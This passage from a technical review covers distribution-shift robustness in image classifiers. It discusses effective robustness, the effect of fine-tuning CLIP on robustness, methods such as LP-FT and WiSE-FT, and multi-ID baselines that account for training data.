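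| OOD data | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Models were most accurate on a corruption when their training images had a frequency profile similar to that of the corrupted images, and in those cases in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicted accuracy on the corruption well. On the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1, ID accuracy predicted accuracy well under all three kinds of training.

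This complicates the use of ρ, because augmentation can change the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy instead of lifting models a fixed distance above one line. Without augmentation, the average slope for Gaussian noise was −1.11, so networks that were better on clean images tended to be worse on noisy ones. ρ would mean little when measured from such a line. Pruning could have the same effect. Methods that search a network's random starting weights for a good sub-network increased resistance to high-frequency corruptions, again with a negative slope.

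Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also studied weight ensembling, which averages the weights of a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version. Among 33 such averages built from CLIP models, ID accuracy explained only 48% of the variance on ObjectNet. They also measured how abruptly each model's predictions change when the positions of edges and shapes are disturbed, and this measure explained 96%. However, the 33 averages come from just three networks, and no measure was the best predictor across all shifts and types of model. The study is correlational, so it cannot show that making a network less sensitive to such disturbances would make it more robust.

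An experiment in *CNS-Bench* gives more direct evidence for matching the shift. The benchmark uses an image generator to make pictures of ImageNet objects in 14 altered forms, eight of them styles such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of these images and ordinary ImageNet ones raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. So τ was +10.2, and ρ must have risen by more than that, because lower ID accuracy also lowers the predicted OOD accuracy. But the generated styles were largely modeled on those in ImageNet-R, so the experiment tests how well fine-tuning prepares a model for a known shift.

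Even for changes of style, an augmentation that helps on one dataset may not help on another. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tested several methods on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in styles such as clip art and product photographs. On styles left out of training, ordinary training reached 68.2%, AugMix 68.5% and DeepAugment only 44.7%. These are raw accuracies, but with a τ of −23.5, DeepAugment was no use in that setup, whatever its ρ. It had gained 6 points on ImageNet-R, so the details of the dataset or the training procedure must matter a great deal.

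### Larger models, new architectures and longer training

Several recent studies apply the same control for ID accuracy to choices that developers make for reasons other than robustness, such as model size. *CNS-Bench* concludes that larger networks have higher OOD accuracy because their ID accuracy is higher. It bases this on a partial correlation, which removes the part of both model size and OOD accuracy that ID accuracy predicts, then correlates what remains. For DeiT3, a family of five vision transformers, the partial correlation was −0.358, so larger networks did slightly worse OOD at equal ID accuracy.

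Five networks are few for such a calculation, and the answer may depend on the ID test set. On unaltered generated images, all five scored 91% or 92%, and the larger networks did no better than the smaller ones. On the most strongly altered images, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 77% for the smallest network to 81% for the largest. If the unaltered generated images were the ID test set, ID accuracy could not explain that rise. But the study's ID accuracies appear to come from ImageNet itself, where larger networks usually score higher.

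Its comparison of training methods lacks this control. Vision transformers pretrained on unlabeled images lost less accuracy than one trained only on labeled images, but they were also more accurate on the unaltered images, at 91–92% compared with 87%.

*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) tested whether architecture affects a network's response to changes in image scale once its ordinary accuracy is known. It summarized each network's response in one number and predicted that number from ordinary accuracy. The correlation stayed between −0.86 and −0.91 whichever network the study left out, and adding the architecture family did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.55). Ordinary accuracy accounts for most of the variation between networks, but such a test can miss modest differences, and the study does report some between individual architectures.

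Differences in training length can also make a technique appear to affect robustness. Ponnock stopped each run once ID accuracy had stopped improving noticeably. Three runs of the same attention-copying technique, differing only in random seed, ended between epochs 145 and 290, and the ones that ended early looked less robust. When Ponnock let all three finish, two had OOD/ID ratios that differed from fine-tuning's by less than the preset threshold of 0.01. The apparent effect of the technique in the stopped runs was therefore largely due to incomplete training.

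Ponnock then tested a proposed remedy, a penalty that makes different parts of the attention map focus on different places. The penalty changed the maps as intended, moving them halfway toward those of the fine-tuned networks on the relevant measure, but it had no detectable effect on robustness at equal ID accuracy. A small effect remains possible because the study used small networks, 100 ImageNet classes and three seeds.

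### Which of the 2020 conclusions still stand

The advice to control for ID accuracy has held up best, but many studies still don't follow it. For example, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that pre-training on ImageNet raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on real-world datasets with several shifts from 52.6% to 67.8%. That is a large practical gain, but readers can't tell from raw accuracy how much of it is specific to the shifts.

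Corruptions and attacks still shouldn't be treated as general substitutes for natural shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that even the direction of the relationship between adversarial and OOD robustness can depend on the training data. Among convolutional networks trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, those more resistant to adversarial attacks tended to be less robust on OOD data, but networks trained on the 21,000-class version did not show this pattern.

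Most robustness techniques available in 2020 bring little or no improvement on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. This finding doesn't extend to all natural shifts, because DeepAugment with AugMix clearly works on renditions. A developer who expects a particular kind of shift has good reason to try augmentation that imitates it, and should then measure τ on real examples of that shift.

Taori and colleagues' conclusion about extra data has changed the most. They found that larger and more diverse datasets were the only approach with broad benefits, but that those benefits were small and inconsistent. The benefits are still inconsistent, but they can now be large. CLIP and similar models later scored far above the baseline on several natural shifts at once. In *Beyond Accuracy*, most of the 15 models with the highest OOD accuracy were trained on images together with text.

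## Measuring pre-trained models before, during and after fine-tuning

A pre-trained model such as CLIP contributes several points to the scatter plot. Its zero-shot accuracies give the first, each copy of the network saved partway through fine-tuning (a checkpoint) adds another, and the fully fine-tuned model gives the last. The test sets and baseline function stay the same, so the usual subtraction gives ρ at every stage.

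The zero-shot point requires a way to turn the model's output into the task's classes. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the class whose caption is closest. A conventional classifier has a fixed list of classes, so someone has to map them by hand to the new task's classes.

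Such details can change ρ. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried writing captions from each shifted dataset's own class names. This raised average effective robustness by 5 points over using ImageNet's classes throughout, mostly because of a few datasets whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. For example, ImageNet has no general class for people, so models limited to its classes can label a person in the YouTube frames only as a baseball player, a bridegroom or a scuba diver.

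### CLIP before and after adaptation to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts. Every zero-shot version had a much higher ρ than existing ImageNet models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift was up to 75% smaller. Their best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as an ordinary ResNet-101. On ImageNetV2 it scored 70.1%, where Andreassen and colleagues' curve predicts 64.2%, so ρ was about +5.9 percentage points.

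The advantage was far larger on renditions. CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, which has about the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP. CLIP also scored 77.2% on ImageNet-A, although any model whose errors differ from a ResNet-50's has an advantage on that set.

They then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by linear probing, which trains a new final layer on the ImageNet training set and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and did not change significantly on the two video sets. It clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet, where it reached 75.9%. The curve predicts 75.8% at the new ImageNet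 accuracy, so ρ was now only about +0.1.

CLIP's higher ImageNet accuracy only partly explains the loss. When the new layer was trained on 16 labeled images per class, CLIP had the same ImageNet accuracy as in zero-shot use but was less robust. Training on more ImageNet examples reduced ρ further.

Zero-shot models may do well because they have never trained on ImageNet and so cannot have learned patterns that hold only there. Radford and colleagues note that the large and varied training data or the use of captions could also be responsible. Captions alone don't seem to be enough, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images roughly follow the ordinary line.

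### ImageNet models on CIFAR-10

Miller and colleagues ran a zero-shot test without captions. They gave enlarged CIFAR-10 images to networks trained on ImageNet and allowed only answers that correspond to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The networks had not trained on CIFAR-10 or its reproduction, CIFAR-10.2. Their accuracies formed a separate trend well above the ordinary line and closer to the diagonal.

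Two zero-shot CLIP models, by contrast, were only slightly above the ordinary line. Zero-shot use can therefore produce a high ρ without language, but its size depends on the model and the test sets. Fine-tuning the ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 brought them back to the ordinary line.

The zero-shot networks still lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, although they had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues conclude that accuracy usually drops both because models adapt to peculiarities of CIFAR-10 during training and because the new images are somewhat harder for current methods.

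### Tracking effective robustness through fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured what happens between the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned stages. They took six common networks pre-trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a Wide ResNet, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Big Transfer (BiT) networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The BiT networks had been pre-trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

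After every epoch, they computed ρ on CIFAR-10.1 for the CIFAR-10 models and on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R for the ImageNet models. They repeated most experiments five times and averaged the ρ of checkpoints with similar in-distribution accuracy.

In pre-trained models, effective robustness (ρ) started near zero, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The same architectures trained from random weights had no significant ρ at any point. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the final layer instead of the whole network, made little difference.

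On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, however, even the model that lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 still had some at the end of fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds that, over five natural shifts, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet are less robust than zero-shot CLIP models but still significantly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet. A study that tests only ImageNetV2 could therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning removes all the robustness benefit of pre-training.

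Three properties of the data affected the height of the peak.

- **Amount.** Pre-training on larger random fractions of JFT raised the peak on CIFAR-10.1, which then leveled off. The highest value came from a model that had used 32 million images. All the models trained for the same number of steps, which may explain why more data stopped helping.
- **Diversity.** For the two larger BiT networks, JFT gave the highest peaks and the 1,000-class ImageNet the lowest. The smallest network broke this pattern and did best after pre-training on ImageNet alone. An extra round of training on ImageNet between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 cost about one point.
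- **Difficulty.** In single runs with a ResNet-18, fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher ρ than fine-tuning on 5,000 easy or random ones, but lower final ID accuracy.

Larger networks also tended to have higher peaks. The three pre-training sets differ in both size and variety, so comparing them does not fully separate the effects of the two.

The models with high ρ made unusual errors, as Mania and Sra had guessed for CLIP. All the standard ImageNet models misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images. A BiT network at its peak ρ got 237 of these images right, or about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% of them right. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and the team saw no pattern in them.

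Both models also correctly classified many images that more accurate models missed, which violated Mania and Sra's first condition for a line. The second condition, a limited shift, still held. But unusual errors are not enough for a high ρ. After CLIP was adapted to ImageNet, it still made some of these errors, yet its ρ on ImageNetV2 was close to zero.

### Failed attempts to keep the peak

Andreassen and colleagues then tried, mostly on CIFAR-10, to combine the high ρ seen midway through fine-tuning with the high accuracy reached at the end.

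- They mixed ImageNet images back into the fine-tuning data, at up to 100 batches for each CIFAR-10 batch. Without this, a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With it, the network finished at 63% on ImageNet, but its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 still disappeared.
- They mapped the CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes so that the network could keep its pre-trained final layer.
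- They penalized changes to the weights of that layer. A weak penalty did not help, and a strong one prevented the network from reaching high ID accuracy.
- They gradually removed the easiest images, leaving 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 by the last epoch. In other runs they switched an accurate model to hard images only, which raised ρ but lowered ID accuracy.

The first result is the most informative. In ordinary fine-tuning, models forget the pre-training task and lose effective robustness at the same time, but preventing most of the forgetting did not prevent the loss of effective robustness.

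### Why ρ can fall while the model improves

Both ID and OOD accuracy increased as these models lost their effective robustness. A developer who stopped at the highest ρ would therefore have chosen a checkpoint with lower accuracy on both shifted and ordinary images.

Fitting a linear probe to CLIP has the same effect on ImageNetV2. It raises ID accuracy, which raises the curve's predicted OOD accuracy by 11.6 points, from 64.2% to 75.8%. Actual OOD accuracy rises by only 5.8 points, so ρ falls by 5.8. On ImageNet-R, actual accuracy fell along with ρ, so the loss of robustness left users with a model that makes more errors on those images.

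Part of the rise and fall of ρ also comes from the shape of the baseline. If a model's OOD accuracy equals its ID accuracy, its ρ is the full drop that the baseline predicts. The second column below gives this drop for Andreassen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curve. The third shows ρ for a hypothetical model that always avoids 30% of the predicted drop.

| ID accuracy (%) | ρ with no drop (points) | ρ when avoiding 30% of the drop (points) |
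|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| 75 | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| 90 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 98 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The imaginary model's ρ rises and then falls by more than two thirds, even though the model avoids the same share of the predicted drop at every stage. When Andreassen and colleagues plotted ρ as a share of the predicted drop, most of the initial rise disappeared, and the real models' share declined slowly through most of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did reduce their robustness, but the peak in ρ makes the change look more sudden than it was.

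Other measures can move in the opposite direction. In Ponnock's runs, the OOD/ID ratio rose with training while the residual fell. Anyone comparing checkpoints should therefore report ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and ρ for each.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains one way fine-tuning can lower accuracy under distribution shift. A network's features are the numbers it computes just before its final layer, or head. Ordinary fine-tuning starts with a random head, whose large errors cause training to change the features at the same time as the head. The features change most for images like those in the fine-tuning data. The head learns to fit these altered features, so it works less well on unfamiliar images, whose features have changed less.

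To illustrate the mechanism with a small invented example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pre-training has already produced the ideal feature, also x₁ + x₂. The head multiplies this feature by a number v. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

1. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns v = 1, which is correct for every input.
2. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the weight on x₁. It never changes the weight on x₂, because no training example depends on it.
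3. With very small training steps, it ends with the feature 1.27x₁ + x₂ and v = 0.79. The output is x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is perfect on the fine-tuning data and wrong whenever x₂ matters.

Their remedy, LP-FT, first trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. In the example, the probe already gives the correct answer, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning can still improve them, but it needs to change them less because it starts from smaller errors.

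Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts, with CLIP and several other pre-trained networks. The table shows average accuracies in percent.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

They report OOD accuracy rather than ρ, but in some cases ID accuracy can explain little of the gain. Networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored 97.3% on that dataset with full fine-tuning and 97.5% with LP-FT, but 82.4% and 90.7% on STL-10. Because their ID accuracies are nearly the same, almost all of the 8.3-point difference on STL-10 is a difference in ρ.

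Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using OOD test accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on the shifted sets, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Measurements of the features also agreed with the theory. On a task of recognizing animals from unfamiliar subgroups, full fine-tuning changed the features of ID images slightly more than those of OOD images. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) changed both by roughly a twentieth as much.

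Full fine-tuning beat linear probing when the pre-trained features were poor or the two test sets were very similar. On CIFAR-10.1 it scored 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for linear probing and 93.5% for LP-FT.

Distorted features cannot be the only reason ρ disappears. Andreassen and colleagues trained only the final layer of their pre-trained BiT networks, and CLIP's ρ on ImageNetV2 nearly vanished after a linear probe. The features did not change in either case, so the new head was enough to remove the advantage on a close copy of ImageNet.

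LP-FT can also backfire outside classification. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted a driving model trained in simulation to real camera images. After fine-tuning on 1,000 frames, the model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkened images as before, and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. With LP-FT the reactions were stronger still, by factors of 1.96 and 1.60. Features learned in simulation may not be good enough to meet the method's assumptions.

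### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, leave the fine-tuning procedure alone and change the network afterward. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − a)·θ_zero-shot + a·θ_fine-tuned.

Here θ stands for all the weights, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. As a increases from 0 to 1, the network's accuracies trace a curve on the scatter plot from the zero-shot point to the fine-tuned one. For CLIP, this curve bends upward and to the right, above the baseline and beyond both endpoints.

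The table shows results for the best CLIP model with a = 0.5. All values except ρ are percentages. Wortsman and colleagues plot their models against a baseline, but their table gives accuracies. The ρ values below come from Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNetV2 curve.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | +5.8 | 73.4 |
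| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | +0.3 | 72.6 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, final layer | 83.7 | 76.3 | +2.8 | 75.9 |
| WiSE-FT, full network | 86.8 | 79.5 | +1.8 | 76.9 |

The full WiSE-FT model has the highest accuracy of the five on ImageNet, on ImageNetV2 and on average under shift, yet its ρ on ImageNetV2 is less than a third of the zero-shot model's. It is still clearly more robust than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, because it scores only 0.6 points higher on ImageNet but 8.3 points higher on average under shift.

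A cruder way to combine the models is to choose one at random for each image. With the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models, this would give 81.4% on ImageNet, about 73.7% on ImageNetV2 and a ρ of +3.1. That ρ is higher than WiSE-FT's, although the random mixture is more than 5 points less accurate than WiSE-FT on both test sets. Wortsman and colleagues found that weight averaging was at least as accurate as such mixtures at every value of a, on ImageNet and all five shifts.

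"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends a = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Choosing a to maximize average accuracy on the five shifts raised that average only from 76.9% to 77.4%, and this choice used the test results. With a fixed at 0.5, WiSE-FT also beat ordinary fine-tuning on six further shifts, by 1.7 points (CIFAR-10.1) to 23.2 points (YTBB-Robust), and lost at most 0.3 points of in-distribution accuracy.

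Averaging also makes the outcome less dependent on training settings. For one smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy could not have known which learning rate was better under shift.

The reason for the improvement is clearest when only the final layer changes, since averaging its weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so when they disagree, the more suitable one usually prevails. (ImageNetV2 is an exception, which fits its close similarity to ImageNet.)

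This explanation is incomplete for whole networks because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives accuracy no better than chance. The zero-shot and fine-tuned networks share a starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, but it is not known why.

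### Robust fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly try to keep the model close to its pre-trained state during fine-tuning, and their main comparisons usually report ID and OOD accuracy instead of ρ. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalize differences between the model's outputs and those of a "teacher", an average of the model's earlier versions. The usual teacher gives most weight to recent versions, so it becomes almost identical to the model as training settles, and the penalty fades. Their teacher gives extra weight to versions from the beginning and end of training, which keeps the penalty active. They report higher OOD accuracy and better-calibrated confidence for three CLIP architectures.

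*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, by Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), constrains which visual concepts the model uses during fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks features down into many separate components, first identifies concepts such as "ladder" in zero-shot CLIP. Fine-tuning can then strengthen or weaken the concepts already active for an image, but a penalty discourages adding others.

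Before testing this, they measured what share of the original components other methods kept. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 19%, WiSE-FT 43%, and a simple penalty on changes to the features 67%. The simple penalty recovered most of the robustness, so the more elaborate method has limited room to improve. They too judge their method by ID and OOD accuracy.

Readers can still calculate ρ when a paper gives both accuracies for each test set. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives them for a smaller CLIP model. With the ImageNetV2 curve, ρ is +6.4 for the zero-shot model, +0.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and +1.2 with WiSE-FT, much the same pattern as in the larger model. WiSE-FT again had the highest average accuracy under shift, at 66.6%, compared with 62.6% for zero-shot CLIP and 60.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

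Some newer methods can also be combined with older ones. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) penalizes changes in the function the network computes, and reports further gains in both ID accuracy and OOD robustness from adding weight averaging. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts is correct, so its gains don't directly measure ρ.

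## Comparing models trained on different data

The horizontal axis of the scatter plot shows a model's in-distribution accuracy only if the model was trained on data like the ID test set. CLIP was trained on captioned web images, so the ImageNet test set is somewhat shifted for it. Its ImageNet accuracy may therefore understate its accuracy on data like its training data, and that alone can raise its ρ.

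Zero-shot CLIP models have some of the largest values of ρ when compared with ImageNet-trained baselines. This may be because their broad training data makes them more robust, or because ImageNet is a misleading basis for the comparison.

### Why CLIP lies above the ImageNet line

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. It was trained on more images, from other sources, with captions instead of class labels. Its contrastive loss rewards matching each image to its own caption, and at test time it receives the classes as written prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences separately and concluded that the choice of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness.

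To isolate the effect of captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" uses images that have both captions and labels. Its dataset consists of 463,622 ImageNet training images traced back to Flickr, with the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers wrote. For 94% of the images, this text names the correct class. The paper compares a CLIP model trained on the images and their text with a classifier that has the same image network and was trained on the same images and their labels.

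The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line. The best captioned model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, where Andreassen and colleagues' curve predicts 23.0%. Starting from OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not ρ. However, these models are weak, and the best one got only 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch right, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit of language on sketches.

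In a second experiment, the team removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does have a positive ρ. They pre-trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

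The other candidate explanations did no better. Some of the more than one hundred variations of CLIP's prompts raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses does. Models trained on ImageNet images with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. The earlier subsampling experiments had shown that training on more images from one source moves a model along its line, not above it.

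### Different sources help on different shifts

If the training images matter most, the next step is to find out which ones help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public sources of captioned images: Flickr (YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from general web pages, Conceptual Captions and LAION. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million images.

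No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and Shutterstock and the two general web collections did best on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources fell on nearly the same line. A single shifted test set is therefore a poor measure of the robustness that a dataset provides.

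Training on a mixture of two sources produced effective robustness between that of each source alone, rather than combining their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the lines for the two sources, as did a model trained on all 30 million images. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models put them on nearly the same line as a model trained on the mixture, so developers can test a mixture this way with less compute than training on it would take.

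Nguyen and colleagues also explain why each training distribution has its own line. They analyze linear classifiers with two classes. Let u_train be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and u_test the same direction in a test set. In high dimensions, a classifier's accuracy satisfies

probit(acc_test) = k · s_test · cos(u_test, u_train),

where s_test measures how clearly the classes separate in the test data. The factor k depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training method, but it is the same for every test set. Dividing the OOD equation by the ID equation removes k and gives the slope of the line:

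slope = [s_OOD · cos(u_OOD, u_train)] / [s_ID · cos(u_ID, u_train)].

More data or a better training method therefore moves a classifier along its line, while different training data changes the slope. The slope can rise because the training data resembles the OOD test set more, which increases the numerator, or because it resembles the ID test set less, which reduces the denominator.

In an invented case of a smaller denominator, a classifier trained on ImageNet-like data matches the ID test set perfectly and scores 84.1% there and 73.9% under shift. A classifier trained on web data also scores 73.9% under shift, but its cosine with the ID test set is 0.8, so it scores only 78.8% there. At that ID accuracy, the first classifier's line predicts 69.6% under shift. The web-trained classifier therefore has a ρ of +4.3 points, although its accuracy under shift is the same as the first classifier's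 and its ID accuracy is lower.

### Two ID test sets with opposite results

Shi and colleagues showed that this problem affects real comparisons. They plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy for 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC. The line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. When they replaced the ImageNet test set with one made from YFCC images, the ImageNet models were mostly on the higher line.

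The OOD accuracies were the same in both plots, but each group looked more robust when the ID test set came from the other group's training data. A similar reversal occurred between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test set. On ImageNet-R, switching the ID test set to YFCC closed the gap without reversing it, and the two groups had similar ImageNet-R accuracy at equal YFCC accuracy.

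Nguyen and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that "in-distribution" is unclear for a model trained on general web data, and treat effective robustness as a comparison between two fixed test sets. People do about equally well on ImageNet and its variants, so an ideal model should too, whatever its training data. On this reading, both of Shi and colleagues' plots are correct. The first compares how much accuracy models lose between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and the second how much they lose between YFCC and ImageNetV2. Neither supports a general claim that one group of models is more robust.

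### Multi-ID effective robustness

Shi and colleagues' solution is to use one ID test set for each training distribution and predict OOD accuracy from all of them together. For two test sets with accuracies x and y, the baseline function is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x·logit(x) + w_y·logit(y) + b),

and multi-ID effective robustness is ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)). On the logit scale, the baseline is a plane instead of a line. Ordinary least squares determines w_x, w_y and b, exactly as in the version with one ID test set.

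Suppose, with invented numbers, that w_x = 0.6 for ImageNet, w_y = 0.4 for LAION, and b = −0.5. Two models both score 40% on ImageNet, but the one trained on ImageNet scores 35% on the LAION test set and the one trained on LAION scores 60%. The plane predicts OOD accuracies of 27.1% and 35.9%, respectively. If the models reach these accuracies, both have a ρ of zero. A line that used only ImageNet accuracy and passed through the first model would give the second a ρ of +8.8 percentage points.

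YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues built their ID test sets automatically:

1. They searched the tags of each YFCC image, or the whole caption of each LAION image, for ImageNet class names.
2. They kept an image only if the text matched a single class, and used that class as its label.
3. From every class with at least 100 such images, they set 50 aside for testing and removed them from the training data.

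This produced 22,550 YFCC images in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION images in 408 classes. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so some must be wrong. A model trained on similar captions may score higher by reproducing the errors.

Fitting the plane also requires models with many combinations of the two accuracies. The team trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet and CLIP models on YFCC or on 15 million LAION images, using between 5% and 100% of the data. They trained further models on mixtures of ImageNet and one of the web datasets. The table gives results for the LAION comparison, which involved 107 models. "One" means that OOD accuracy is predicted from ImageNet accuracy alone, and "two" means that it is predicted from both ImageNet and LAION accuracy.

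| OOD test set | R²: one | R²: two | Mean ρ of LAION models: one | Mean ρ of LAION models: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |

The results with one test set use a line fitted to all 107 models, whereas most earlier work fitted it only to ImageNet models. On ImageNet-R, the ImageNet models therefore have a mean ρ of −9.45, and the two groups are almost 19 points apart. With the plane, the ImageNet models' mean is −0.54, and the gap almost disappears.

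The change was smaller for CLIP models trained on YFCC, whose average ρ over the four shifts fell from +2.59 to +0.77. A drop also appeared in models trained without language supervision. On CIFAR-10.2, models trained on ImageNet had an average ρ of +3.91 with CIFAR-10 as the only ID test set and +0.56 with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than standard classifiers once the comparison accounts for their training data.

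### How much the plane can show

The small averages in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the plane was fitted to the same models it is used to evaluate. Least squares makes the residuals of all the fitted models average zero on the logit scale, and it can do the same for each group separately. If the ImageNet and LAION models form two parallel lines when one ID accuracy is plotted against the other, adding the second accuracy has the same effect as giving each group its own intercept. With only those two groups, each group's mean residual would then be exactly zero, however robust its models were.

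The models trained on mixtures make such a fit harder, since the same plane has to pass close to them too. They also allow a fair test of the plane when they are left out of the fit. When Shi and colleagues did this, the plane's average error on them rose only from 1.19 to 1.56 points on ImageNet-R, but nearly doubled on ObjectNet, from 1.47 to 2.91. So the plane describes a real pattern, at least for models whose training data mix the two sources.

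Models not used in the fit are the most informative. The table shows their mean ρ with one and with two ID test sets. The OpenCLIP models, from an open reproduction of CLIP, were trained on the full LAION-400M. Shi and colleagues made the others by fine-tuning their own LAION models on ImageNet, with or without WiSE-FT's weight averaging.

| OOD test set | OpenCLIP: one, two | Ordinary fine-tuning: one, two | WiSE-FT: one, two |
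|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.70, +0.38 | −0.12, +0.51 | +1.72, +0.81 |
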